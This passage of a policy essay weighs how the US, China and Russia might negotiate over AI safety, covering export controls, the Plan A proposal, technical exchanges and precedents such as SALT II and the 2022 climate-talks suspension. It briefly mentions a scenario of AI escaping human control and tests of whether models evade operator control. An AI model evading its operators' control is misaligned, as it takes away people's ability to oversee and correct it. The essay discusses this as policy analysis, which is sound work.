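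Perimeter dates from the Cold War, and an automatic system need not use AI. Moscow could therefore promise to keep AI out of the decision to launch without necessarily changing Perimeter. A promise that humans will always make the decision would be more demanding, and American negotiators would want to know at what point, if any, a Russian officer has to act before the missiles leave. Russia has good military reason not to answer, because the explanation would help an enemy work out how to stop the system.

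Sullivan noted that Russian diplomats in international bodies have opposed wording on human control, and Perimeter may help explain why. The diplomats may also have been reluctant to endorse an American proposal while the United States was arming Ukraine.

### Military contacts and the Shenzhen declaration

On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, Russia and the United States agreed in Abu Dhabi to restore the high-level military contacts that had stopped shortly before the invasion. The agreement came at the end of two days of talks among American, Russian and Ukrainian delegates on ending the war, according to AFP's *Russia, US agree to resume military contacts at Ukraine talks* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military-to-military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026) reports that the US military's European Command confirmed the agreement.

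The contacts resumed through negotiations about Ukraine, which fits Moscow's argument that it could not discuss security with Washington separately from the war. They could help somewhat with AI safety. For example, if a Russian drone malfunctioned near an American ship, a general in Moscow could explain this to an American counterpart before anyone fired back. But the agreement did not restore New START's inspections or its limits.

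It also did not settle the argument over strategic stability. According to bne IntelliNews' *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US*, Ryabkov has repeatedly accused Washington of wanting military superiority instead of parity, while American officials have warned that a lack of dialogue makes a miscalculation more likely.

The next chance to discuss AI came on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour and a half. Chinese state media had indicated that the leaders would discuss AI, trade and the wars in Ukraine and Iran, according to *Путін Сі та Трамп ухвалили спільну декларацію за підсумками зустрічі* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Their joint declaration does not mention AI or either war. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) publishes the full text, which has the same four points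 as the White House version reproduced in Sputnik's *Trump, Putin, Xi Discussed International Situation, Strategic Stability* (2026).

In the first three points, the leaders committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum, and agreed that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. The third was valuable to Putin because the court had issued a warrant for his arrest in 2023. In the fourth, they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. They also promised a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

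The promise did not include a date, an agenda or the names of any officials. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the leaders set out no steps to limit their arsenals or manage nuclear risks. Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would cut his own by 2,000, which he called "a hard thing to do". Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first. He may have been showing some flexibility, but one omission is weak evidence of a new policy.

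If the three governments hold this dialogue, it would be the closest replacement for the one that ended in 2022, and China would be part of it from the start. American officials could propose discussing AI as a source of nuclear risk, as the NSCAI suggested in 2021. The dialogue could also cover the crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers that Xi proposed in Shenzhen. But China and Russia would have to agree, and although Trump and Xi discussed military AI with each other in Shenzhen, they did not include it in the declaration with Putin.

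### What Russia could sell or buy

AI has also come up between Washington and Moscow as a business opportunity. The 28-point draft peace plan for Ukraine, which became public in November 2025, listed AI and data centres among the fields for long-term US-Russian economic cooperation, along with energy and rare-earth mining in the Arctic. The list appeared in a passage about bringing Russia back into the world economy, which made AI cooperation part of what Russia would receive for making peace. The draft did not require any commitment on AI safety.

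Russia has less to offer on AI safety than China does. None of the most capable AI models is Russian, so a Russian promise to slow their development would be worth little. Russian companies also have few methods for testing such models that American companies would want to learn. American export controls on advanced chips give the United States even less reason to seek a pacing deal with Russia, since a country that is far behind cannot easily use a pause to overtake the leader.

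A Russian commitment to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons would extend the pledge made in Peru to Moscow's arsenal. It might also make it easier for China to go beyond that pledge, since China and Russia would no longer disagree on the subject. Washington would presumably offer something in return if it believed the promise.

Russia could also offer to limit particular weapons, such as Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general who took part in the Track 2 talks, doubted that it was effective enough to add much to Russia's deterrent. In his annex to the report by Ivanov and colleagues, he advised freezing its development if it stood in the way of a successor to New START. Poseidon would then resemble Nixon's Safeguard, because it worries the other side but some of its owner's experts see little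 military need for it. However, Moscow would be limiting a nuclear weapon, and any benefit to AI safety would be incidental.

Before the war, Moscow's demands in return for agreements on strategic weapons included limits on American missile defences and an end to NATO's expansion. Pifer expected the fighting to harden some of its demands. An American official had estimated that 20 to 60 percent of Russia's air-launched cruise missiles failed, and Russia had used up much of its stock of precision weapons, so Russian negotiators might insist more strongly on limiting the large American arsenal of such missiles. He also thought Moscow would rely more on its tactical nuclear weapons, the weapons Washington most wanted an agreement to cover. The United States would not plausibly make such large concessions in return for a sentence about AI.

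American help with AI safety would not matter much to Moscow either. Russian officials are more concerned about American military AI, which they already describe as a threat. Some experts fear that AI, combined with better space surveillance, could eventually help an attacker destroy a country's retaliatory forces, although Dvorkin thought those forces would adapt. A limit on such uses of AI might therefore interest Moscow, as a limit on Safeguard once did. To offer it, Washington would have to restrain its own military in a field where it expects to be ahead. Such a limit would also be hard to enforce, since in 2021 the NSCAI considered arms control for AI-enabled weapons technically impossible to verify.

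## The case for bargaining over AI safety

China's attempt to bring export controls into the Geneva talks has led American writers to opposite conclusions. McGuire wants to tighten the controls so that Beijing eventually needs a safety agreement more than it does now. Sebastian Mallaby, his colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider loosening them in exchange for one. Neither expects shared danger alone to make China limit its own AI.

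### Bargaining from strength

McGuire thinks the United States and China have a common interest in stopping the release of models with certain dangerous abilities, such as helping a terrorist make a biological weapon. He also thinks they will have to cooperate on this in the long run. But he believes China fears falling further behind the United States more than it fears terrorists with AI, and so will refuse any limit that makes it harder to catch up.

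Part of McGuire's evidence is historical. Leading PLA strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese leaders have also never lived through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. McGuire writes that American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing before that crisis and reached their first two agreements within nine months of it.

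McGuire considers an effective agreement unattainable as long as China thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. He sees three ways to change this. The United States could relax its export controls, let China catch up, and hope that it keeps its word. It could wait for an AI disaster bad enough to frighten China into cooperating. Or it could close every gap in the controls, widen its lead, and negotiate once China is far enough behind to feel threatened. He recommends the third option, which he calls "maximum pressure".

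McGuire would keep the controls themselves off the agenda, on the grounds that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build nuclear weapons. Officials would meanwhile talk only about safety, to establish relationships for a later negotiation. Washington would eventually offer to limit its own AI. He argues that if Chinese leaders saw American models as a profound threat, they would want a negotiation that put even "modest constraints" on those models. Nixon's trade of Safeguard worked similarly, because he offered to limit something that Moscow feared.

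McGuire does not name any of these modest constraints. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes the phrase and his call for constraints on China, but the bargain is hard to judge without an example. A rule that American companies must test their models for biological risks would be a small concession for Washington, but it would not reassure a Chinese general worried about cyberattacks. A ban on using the best models for cyberattacks would interest him much more, but American intelligence agencies would oppose it.

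McGuire thinks a narrower lead would weaken the American position because China would have more hope of catching up and could use its own AI to threaten the United States. Washington's threats to punish cheating would then be less frightening. In a podcast with Mallaby, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he added that China may be faster at putting AI to use. If its models were equally good, the United States could fall behind and would have to trust a stronger China to honour the agreement.

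McGuire also said the Biden administration had considered managing AI jointly with China but rejected the idea as "profoundly more risky" than a large American advantage. Officials believed they could gain and keep that advantage, and they did not think Beijing would cooperate in good faith.

Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* summarises a different argument for tighter controls, made by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. Anthropic argues that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush out products with less testing, and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic competes with the companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict, but its argument is still plausible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent agrees that the American lead matters. During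 the Beijing summit in May 2026, he said he did not think the two governments would be having the same discussions if China were "this far ahead of us".

An essay in Townhall, a conservative American website, offers some evidence from China. Its author met Communist Party advisers, directors of AI laboratories and security strategists there, and reports that their complaints began with export controls. This does not show that Beijing would limit its AI to avoid harsher controls, and under McGuire's plan Washington would not lift the existing ones in return.

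### Whether pressure would bring China to an agreement

Pressure could also give China less reason to talk. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objected that Anthropic had not explained how cooperation on safety would survive the diplomatic damage. Domino Theory quotes his warning that publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying would make technical talks "harder, not easier". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* claims that the contest has already held back work on an international safety framework. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in the newsletter ChinaTalk that Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

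McGuire replies that enemies can cooperate on safety when both benefit. He gave Mallaby the example of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized people from arming a nuclear weapon. Neither side wanted thieves or rogue officers to use a bomb, so the United States quietly cooperated with the Russians on this technology without having to help them build missiles in exchange.

Events since 2024 partly support McGuire. The export controls did not stop Xi from agreeing to the nuclear pledge. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in May 2026 to resume talks on AI even though they were still arguing about chips. But Washington has never tried the maximum pressure he recommends, and neither agreement restricted AI development.

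McGuire also expects pressure to make China accept limits, not just to leave room for talks. China's nuclear policy is a discouraging precedent. Beijing has far fewer warheads than Washington, yet Kimmel thinks it is racing for parity rather than negotiating from behind, and he considers this the better parallel to AI. A wider American lead might therefore make China build faster. McGuire could answer that China can tolerate being outnumbered because a few hundred warheads are enough to deter an attack, but that it would have no similar protection against much better AI. The Cold War evidence is mixed. The United States was well ahead when it signed the agreements of 1963, but Moscow accepted the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after it had largely caught up.

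Another difficulty is that widening the American lead would take time. Going from eight months to eighteen, the low end of what McGuire thinks stricter controls could achieve, would take at least ten months even if Chinese progress stopped completely, because a lead measured in months can grow by at most one month per month. It would take twenty months if China advanced at half the American speed. McGuire says that AI models double in capability every four months, and at that rate they would double five times in twenty months. The dangerous models that he wants an agreement to control could easily arrive before the pressure had produced one.

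Mallaby doubts that a very wide lead would be safe. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, he notes that the only country to drop atomic bombs did so while it alone had them, and that nobody used them once others had them too. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* suggests that a country that feared domination might sabotage its rival's AI projects. McGuire's strategy works only if China is frightened enough to make concessions but not so frightened that it takes hostile action such as sabotage.

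### Chips for safety

Mallaby supported the chip controls in a 2023 Washington Post article, but he said they had failed in The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026). He estimated that China was only six months behind, and he had come to worry more about criminals and terrorists getting powerful AI than about China having it.

He is especially worried about open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model, and the developer cannot take it back. But when hackers in Mexico used Claude in a cyberattack, Anthropic could cut off their access because the model ran on computers it controlled. Mallaby fears an open-weight equivalent of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. McGuire shares this worry and says the best open-weight models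 are Chinese.

Mallaby proposes that Washington start talks with Beijing while keeping the export controls in place. It could loosen or remove them if it needed a "sweetener" to reach a deal. Under the deal, each government would review powerful models before release and control how companies released them, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Both would also forbid companies to publish the models' weights. Mallaby expects other countries would then have to accept the same rules, because none has an independent supply of the necessary technology.

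China would be making a real concession, because its companies would have to stop releasing their models openly, a practice that has made them popular abroad. But Beijing might require this anyway. The chief executive of one Chinese AI company told Mallaby that he was not sure how much longer it could keep its models open. The interviewer for The Wire China therefore asked whether a deal was even necessary. Mallaby answered that China might restrict a dangerous model at home but let companies export an open version, since the damage would fall on Western networks. An agreement would still be useful if it prevented that.

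Mallaby's evidence that Beijing would agree is thin, as he admits. He spent eight days in China and had about thirty conversations about AI, in which people often brought up safety before he did. His book's translator warned him that the Communist Party had little willingness to do anything but accelerate.

Few serious authors defend trading chips for AI safety, and even Mallaby calls it only "a trade worth considering". Singer wants Washington to reject any such deal and thinks a grand bargain to ease the whole AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. A column in the Jewish World Review opposes trading either chips or tariff truces for safety promises. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic talks where officials already discuss them.

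Other writers want a deal between the two presidents but put less emphasis on concessions. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) recommends a threat and a "carrot". Its carrot is that many Chinese academics and some officials already worry about AI. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* calls for Trump and Xi to promise that nobody may develop unsafe AI. Neither government could judge the value of that promise until both agreed on what "unsafe" means.

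Some people who want to relax the controls have reasons unrelated to safety. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, the controls make less sense than they once did because future progress will come from useful applications, and Chinese companies can already get by with domestic chips for those. If Washington relaxed the controls for that reason, it would lose the bargaining chip without asking for anything on safety.

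When the Trump administration relaxed the controls in 2025, it asked for money. In August it let Nvidia and AMD, two American chip designers, sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Fortune (2025) remarked that this turned the controls into "something like a bargaining chip". In December Trump announced that companies could sell more powerful chips for a 25 percent share. According to *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the sale, Beijing reportedly planned to limit purchases of some of these chips and exclude them from its subsidies. China may want the best chips, or the machines to make its own, much more than the chips Washington is willing to sell. MLex also reports that by May 2026 Beijing felt less urgency about getting relief from the controls, because it was making faster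 progress towards self-sufficiency.

### Chips that cannot be recalled

The most serious objection to this exchange is that Washington could not take the chips back if China broke its promise. It could stop further sales, but McGuire says this would take a few years to have its full effect. Kimmel gives a reason to worry about the promise. In 2015 Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies, or knowingly support such theft, but Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge what a hacker intended. With open-weight models, a single violation could defeat the purpose of the deal, since nobody can recall a published model. That violation would at least be visible, while a failure to review a model before release would be much harder to detect.

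Mallaby replies that Washington has made deals with untrustworthy rivals before. It negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons even after Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, put missiles in Cuba. Mallaby also thinks the United States would not be giving up much, since the controls have slowed China only slightly. But he says they have badly disrupted some of China's most important companies, so Beijing could value relief more than Washington would miss the controls. Tollison and Willett's kind of mutually beneficial trade requires such a difference in how the two sides value a concession.

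McGuire thinks the controls are much more valuable to Washington than that. He estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce at most 4 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as Nvidia. Its best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's, and Huawei's own plans imply that it will be seventeen times worse in two years. Since each new generation of models needs more computing power, he thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough to train a leading model in a reasonable time unless it gets American chips. Mallaby judges the controls by the models China has already built, while McGuire predicts their future effect. If McGuire is right, Washington would be trading away the controls just as they became effective.

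Renting chips to China would be safer than selling them. Chinese companies may legally train their models on American cloud services, where the chips stay under American control and the provider can cut off a customer. McGuire concedes that this once had some advantages, but he now regards it as a large loophole. Mallaby asked him how Washington could cut off Chinese users who hid behind front companies. An agreement could address this by giving access only to named companies, for a few months at a time, as long as China kept to the terms. Rented access would be worth less to Beijing than owning the chips, because Washington could end it whenever relations worsened.

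Mallaby's model for the agreement is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which let countries without nuclear weapons have civilian nuclear power if they did not use it to build a bomb. He would supply AI to countries that accepted the safety rules. Jack Goldsmith, a professor at Harvard Law School, told him that the comparison is weak because a bomb is easy to recognise, whereas the same AI model can have both harmless and dangerous uses. The treaty is also a poor precedent for rewarding China. It rewarded countries that gave up the bomb, while Washington and Moscow supported it because neither wanted more nuclear states. McGuire pointed out that China joined only in 1992.

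### Plan A and the larger pacts

Some authors have proposed agreements on the scale of Cold War arms control, though not all of these involve an exchange. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) argues for common safety standards on the grounds that engineered diseases and autonomous cyberattacks would threaten both countries, wherever the AI came from.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is much more specific about what each side would give and get. It was written by forecasters who had previously published a scenario in which AI development escapes human control. They recommend the new scenario, "Plan A", but do not predict it. In it, an agreement between the US and China delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040.

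Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, explains its terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find at least 98.5 percent of existing ones, and put these chips in licensed data centres that each could inspect. Existing companies would continue to train and sell models there, up to a capability ceiling that both countries raised at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries would pause at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans and use AI systems at that level to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

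Alexander argues that China would accept because it has the same fears as the United States and is losing the race, so an "enforced tie" would be an improvement. Plan A would therefore have the United States give up its lead, whereas McGuire wants to make that lead as large as possible before bargaining over it.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that any version of the deal would satisfy both governments. Sharing algorithms and giving Chinese companies time to catch up would attract Beijing, but these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Kimmel thinks China might see even Plan A that way, and notes Beijing's reluctance to accept the openness that arms control requires.

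Kimmel also asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with Beijing, and six participants in Track 2 talks, to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. The former officials gave only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of AI to fix flaws in open-source software, a better than even chance of productive discussion. The Track 2 participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and came largely from his contacts.

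Alexander reports the plan's supporters' estimate that, if China cheated, a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than ten years to give it a decisive advantage. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would benefit from signing and cheating even if its secret project achieved nothing, because the agreement would still slow the United States. A more modest defence, also from the comments, is that Washington would be giving up part of its lead in exchange for several years of safety research, knowing that China would cheat a little and eventually leave.

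Chips cannot be recalled once they are handed over, so *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes "kill switches" that would let each country destroy the other's new chips if the agreement collapsed. Alternatively, the United States would build data centres in Mongolia and China would build them in Canada, where the other country could destroy them without starting a world war. Either arrangement would make the exchange reversible, but each government would have to give its main adversary the power to destroy its most valuable computers. Congress and the PLA seem unlikely to agree to that while they still disagree about hotlines and inspections.

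Neither government could easily run such a pact at present. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that the American and Chinese agencies that know how to test advanced models mostly lack the authority to decide what happens to those models. An American executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to thirty days' access to models before release, but they can decline. Asia Society expects one or two years of work to produce technical exchanges and a few confidence-building measures rather than a single arms control treaty. In Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, Robert Wright says he thinks such narrow agreements will not be enough. He wants much wider economic and scientific contact, partly because it would let each country see more of what the other was doing.

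Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, according to an interview that Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox published on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that Chinese progress mostly depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China. This argument has some support, since Chinese companies train their models partly on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. But the United States would be restricting its own companies before China had promised anything, and China would have less reason to make concessions in return for a slowdown that had already begun.

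## The case for keeping AI safety apart from other disputes

McGuire would leave export controls out of the first talks on AI safety so that Washington can bargain from a bigger lead later. Other American writers want to separate AI safety altogether from chips, tariffs and the rest of the rivalry with China. They think each country already has its own reasons to make AI safe, and that neither should offer the other concessions for acting on them.

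### Exchanging methods instead of concessions

In July 2026 Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander wrote for Brookings that the AI dialogue Trump and Xi had agreed to in May should be a technical exchange rather than a negotiation. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test for a few specific dangers, including AI that helps hackers attack computer networks, AI that makes it easier to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could cripple vital infrastructure. Neither government would owe the other anything for what it learned. The two might eventually discuss limits on releasing models, but only after a gradual exchange had restored some trust.

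MacCarthy and Schonander would keep American demands out of the AI safety talks as well as Chinese ones. China could not use the talks to seek access to the most capable American models, such as Mythos, or relief from export controls. The United States could not use them to press Chinese companies to stop releasing open-weight models, a demand Beijing would see as an attempt to hold back its industry. Their approach would rule out Mallaby's proposal.

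MacCarthy and Schonander take the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as their model. In their view, neither president made human control conditional on the other's promise, and diplomats negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. Sullivan's account suggests that the negotiation was harder than that. Even if MacCarthy and Schonander are right, the statement does not show how talks without bargaining could produce a restraint that one government disliked.

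*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) explains in more detail how two rivals could help each other without a deal. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government would work on AI safety for its own security, whatever the other did, and would share selected methods. He would share a method only if it improved safety much more than performance. He thinks a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary, since an AI disaster in one country could spread to the other.

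American experts could explain how they test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operator's control. China could share its experience from four years of building a regulatory system in which companies register their models and the government requires tests. Singer, Sheehan's colleague, would not let either side share its methods for getting models to disclose sensitive data, or the specialised biological knowledge that developers feed into models. He also wants American officials to work closely with AI companies so that the officials do not accidentally give away trade secrets.

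Sheehan expects the meetings to be informative even if the officials distrust each other. The Americans could not simply believe Chinese officials who said they took a risk seriously, but they could often tell from a detailed conversation whether those officials had thought hard about it. Without such contact, leaders in each country are likely to assume that the other is neglecting safety to win the race.

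Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials offered more work on safety only to get looser chip controls. Nobody yet knows how to keep increasingly powerful AI safe, so progress requires sustained effort, and he doubts that a government would make that effort as a "half-hearted concession". His argument is persuasive for research but less so for single actions that need no enthusiasm. A company that agrees not to publish a model's weights can keep that promise whether or not its government cares about safety.

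"Existential risks can't become bargaining chips," Bloomberg Opinion columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in September 2026. She wants each government to know enough about the other's fears and precautions that neither uses suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. She notes that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain the country's technology. Xi had also objected in July to "overstretching the national security concept". If Washington demanded safety promises in return for chips, it could strengthen Chinese suspicion of the talks.

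Thorbecke also thinks China needs little persuading that the risks are real. Chinese researchers published about 60 percent more papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to Concordia AI. But papers are only a rough measure of what a government will do. Thorbecke also criticises Chinese companies for publishing too few safety results.

Governments can bargain over existential risks, and Thorbecke does not explain in detail how this would do harm. The harm would probably come from retaliation. If Beijing traded incident warnings for access to chips, it would have a reason to stop the warnings whenever Washington blocked a sale. Washington could likewise protest Chinese pressure on Taiwan by no longer sharing test methods. Suspending a dialogue is also easy, so it appeals to a government that wants to show anger without using sanctions or force.

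### Climate talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan

China did this with climate change in 2022. China and the United States are the world's largest emitters of greenhouse gases, and each suffers from the other's emissions, so both had reasons to cooperate despite their other disputes. John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, tried to keep climate separate from those disputes. His adviser Jonathan Pershing told members of Congress in July 2021 that climate and human rights abuses were "things we distinguish, and we can separate out," according to CNN (2021).

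Beijing rejected this within weeks. Wang Yi told Kerry by video link on 1 September that the United States wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis", but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. Cooperation on climate "cannot be divorced from the overall situation of China-U.S. relations", he said, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021). He also asked Washington to stop treating China as a threat.

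Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, still reached an agreement at the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow that November. They promised to set up a working group of officials and experts. A similar group under President Barack Obama had contributed to the Paris climate agreement of 2015, but the first Trump administration scrapped it, as Climate Home News' *US-China climate working group cancelled after Pelosi’s Taiwan visit* recounts.

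On 2 and 3 August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists eight measures that China took in response on 5 August, most of them on subjects that had nothing to do with Taiwan. China cancelled three sets of military talks, including meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and drugs.

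Kerry responded much as Thorbecke might have: "No country should withhold progress on existential transnational issues because of bilateral differences," according to *U.S.-China diplomatic breakdown clouds outlook for global climate progress*. He added that the suspension punished the whole world. The Chinese embassy replied that Beijing had warned Washington well in advance and that "the US cannot represent the whole world," according to China Daily. The embassy promised that China would continue to work on climate change through international bodies. Later that month, Beijing said Washington must dispel the "negative influence" of Pelosi's visit before the talks could resume, according to The Business Standard's *US must dispel Pelosi's 'negative influence' before climate talks*.

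The immediate loss was the working group's first official meeting, which officials had spent months preparing and would probably have held in September. It was likely to cover methane, clean electricity, forests and action by cities. Thom Woodroofe of the Asia Society, who had lobbied for the group, valued it because specialists could help each other with practical problems such as cutting methane emissions. Sheehan wants AI experts to do something similar.

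Experts disagreed about how much the suspension of US-China climate cooperation mattered. In China Dialogue's *The implications of the US and China suspending climate cooperation*, Belinda Schäpe of the think tank E3G said that such channels had made little progress since Glasgow anyway. She thought competition over clean technology might even lead both countries to do more. Li Shuo of Greenpeace East Asia agreed that domestic policy mattered most, but he said earlier exchanges had helped unlock the Paris Agreement and played a part in China's decision to aim for carbon neutrality. A senior American official conceded that the suspension had killed the momentum from Glasgow, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KTVZ.

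The talks did resume. Kerry and Xie had informal exchanges that autumn, but Kerry said a formal restart would have to come from Biden and Xi, according to E&E News' *Biden’s thaw with China could shape the climate talks*. The presidents met in Bali in November 2022, and Kerry told CNN (2022) that week, "Yes, we are talking." CNN's report does not mention any American concession over Taiwan.

CSIS's *Assessing Special Envoy Kerry's Visit to China* found no visible progress in the climate talks by July 2023, and treated Kerry's trip to Beijing that month as their official restart. The two governments did not put the working group into operation until November 2023, fifteen months after the suspension, in the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023). They also agreed to begin technical work on methane immediately and to set 2035 targets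 covering all greenhouse gases. S&P Global (2023) reported that the suspension had significantly delayed their earlier plans.

A pause of that length would probably do more harm in AI, because models improve so quickly. Even a brief closure of an incident channel could be dangerous if Beijing imposed it during a crisis over Taiwan, when each military would be most likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack.

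The episode supports the fear of retaliation, but it also weakens the argument that keeping issues separate protects them. Kerry had tried to keep climate separate from the two countries' other disputes, and Beijing suspended the climate talks anyway. Washington cannot protect AI safety from Chinese retaliation just by refusing to bargain over it.

### SALT II after the invasion of Afghanistan

The United States also experienced this with the Soviet Union, with a signed treaty at stake rather than a working group. Jimmy Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It would have limited each country to a combined total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the start of 1981. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*, the Soviet Union would have had to give up about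 270, while American forces were below the limits and could have grown.

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 June, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, and needed 67 of the 100 senators to approve it. Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* reports that an early count by Alan Cranston, the Senate majority whip, found 50 senators in favour or leaning that way, 30 opposed or likely to be, and 20 undecided. If that count was right, Carter had to win over 17 of the 20.

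The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the SALT II treaty. The White House (1980) said that he still believed the treaty was in America's interest, but that the invasion had made considering it "inappropriate at this time".

Carter's administration had opposed making the treaty depend on Soviet behaviour elsewhere. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, said it had "embraced linkage in a lavish way". Democrats thought Carter was only responding to a lack of votes. *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (Mohr, 1980) reports that Senator Gary Hart believed the president still had confidence in the treaty but feared that the invasion would lead enough senators to reject it. A White House official called it "just not practical" to seek 67 votes in that atmosphere. If the Democrats were right, Carter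 was not trying to use the treaty as leverage. He had wanted to keep it separate from Soviet behaviour elsewhere, but just over a third of the Senate could prevent that by voting against the treaty.

Southerland (1980), in *Delay on SALT*, found that specialists already thought the treaty was unlikely to be ratified that year, if ever, and the Senate never took it up again. The delay did little to punish Moscow, which escaped a binding obligation to reduce its forces and kept troops in Afghanistan until 1989.

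The damage also spread to other talks. In the *United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency Message to the Congress* of January 1981, Carter said that arms control had suffered a "serious setback". Negotiations on nuclear tests, chemical weapons and forces in Europe had made some progress, but he thought their success probably depended on settling the fate of SALT II. Talks on long-range nuclear weapons resumed in 1982 under Ronald Reagan, but the two countries did not sign another treaty limiting those weapons until 1991.

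Neither country ratified SALT II, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022). This gives Sheehan's approach some support, because it suggests that rivals may continue to show restraint without a binding agreement. But American and Soviet negotiators had first spent years agreeing on the limits, and each country could check the other's forces by satellite, so a government that wanted to match its rival's restraint knew what that required.

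A modest exchange of AI test methods has the advantage of not needing 67 votes in the Senate, but it would still need some political support. Semafor reported that when the Trump administration proposed AI talks in May 2026, Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted to see the details, while sceptics thought a dialogue could backfire.

### Separation as a concession

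Keeping AI safety apart from other disputes suits the United States better than China, even though it sounds neutral. If American officials discuss AI safety with China and leave out chips, they get the conversation they asked for and keep their export controls, while Chinese officials have to set aside their main grievance. Wang made a similar complaint in 2021, when he asked for cooperation based on mutual benefit rather than "one-way traffic".

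China has consistently resisted separating individual issues from its wider disputes with the United States. Early in Biden's term, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman rejected treating climate separately, according to Asia Society. When Kerry visited Beijing in 2023, the United States was still pushing for separation and China was explicitly resisting it, CSIS noted. China followed the same policy when it suspended arms control talks over Taiwan in 2024, and so did Russia when it refused to discuss nuclear weapons apart from the war in Ukraine.

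If Beijing agreed to separate AI safety from chips, it would be making a concession and might expect one in return. MacCarthy and Schonander propose a similar exchange, although they reject any quid pro quo. China would leave export controls out of the talks, and the United States would leave out its objections to open-weight models. Agreeing on the agenda would itself be a small bargain, because each government would drop a subject the other did not want to discuss.

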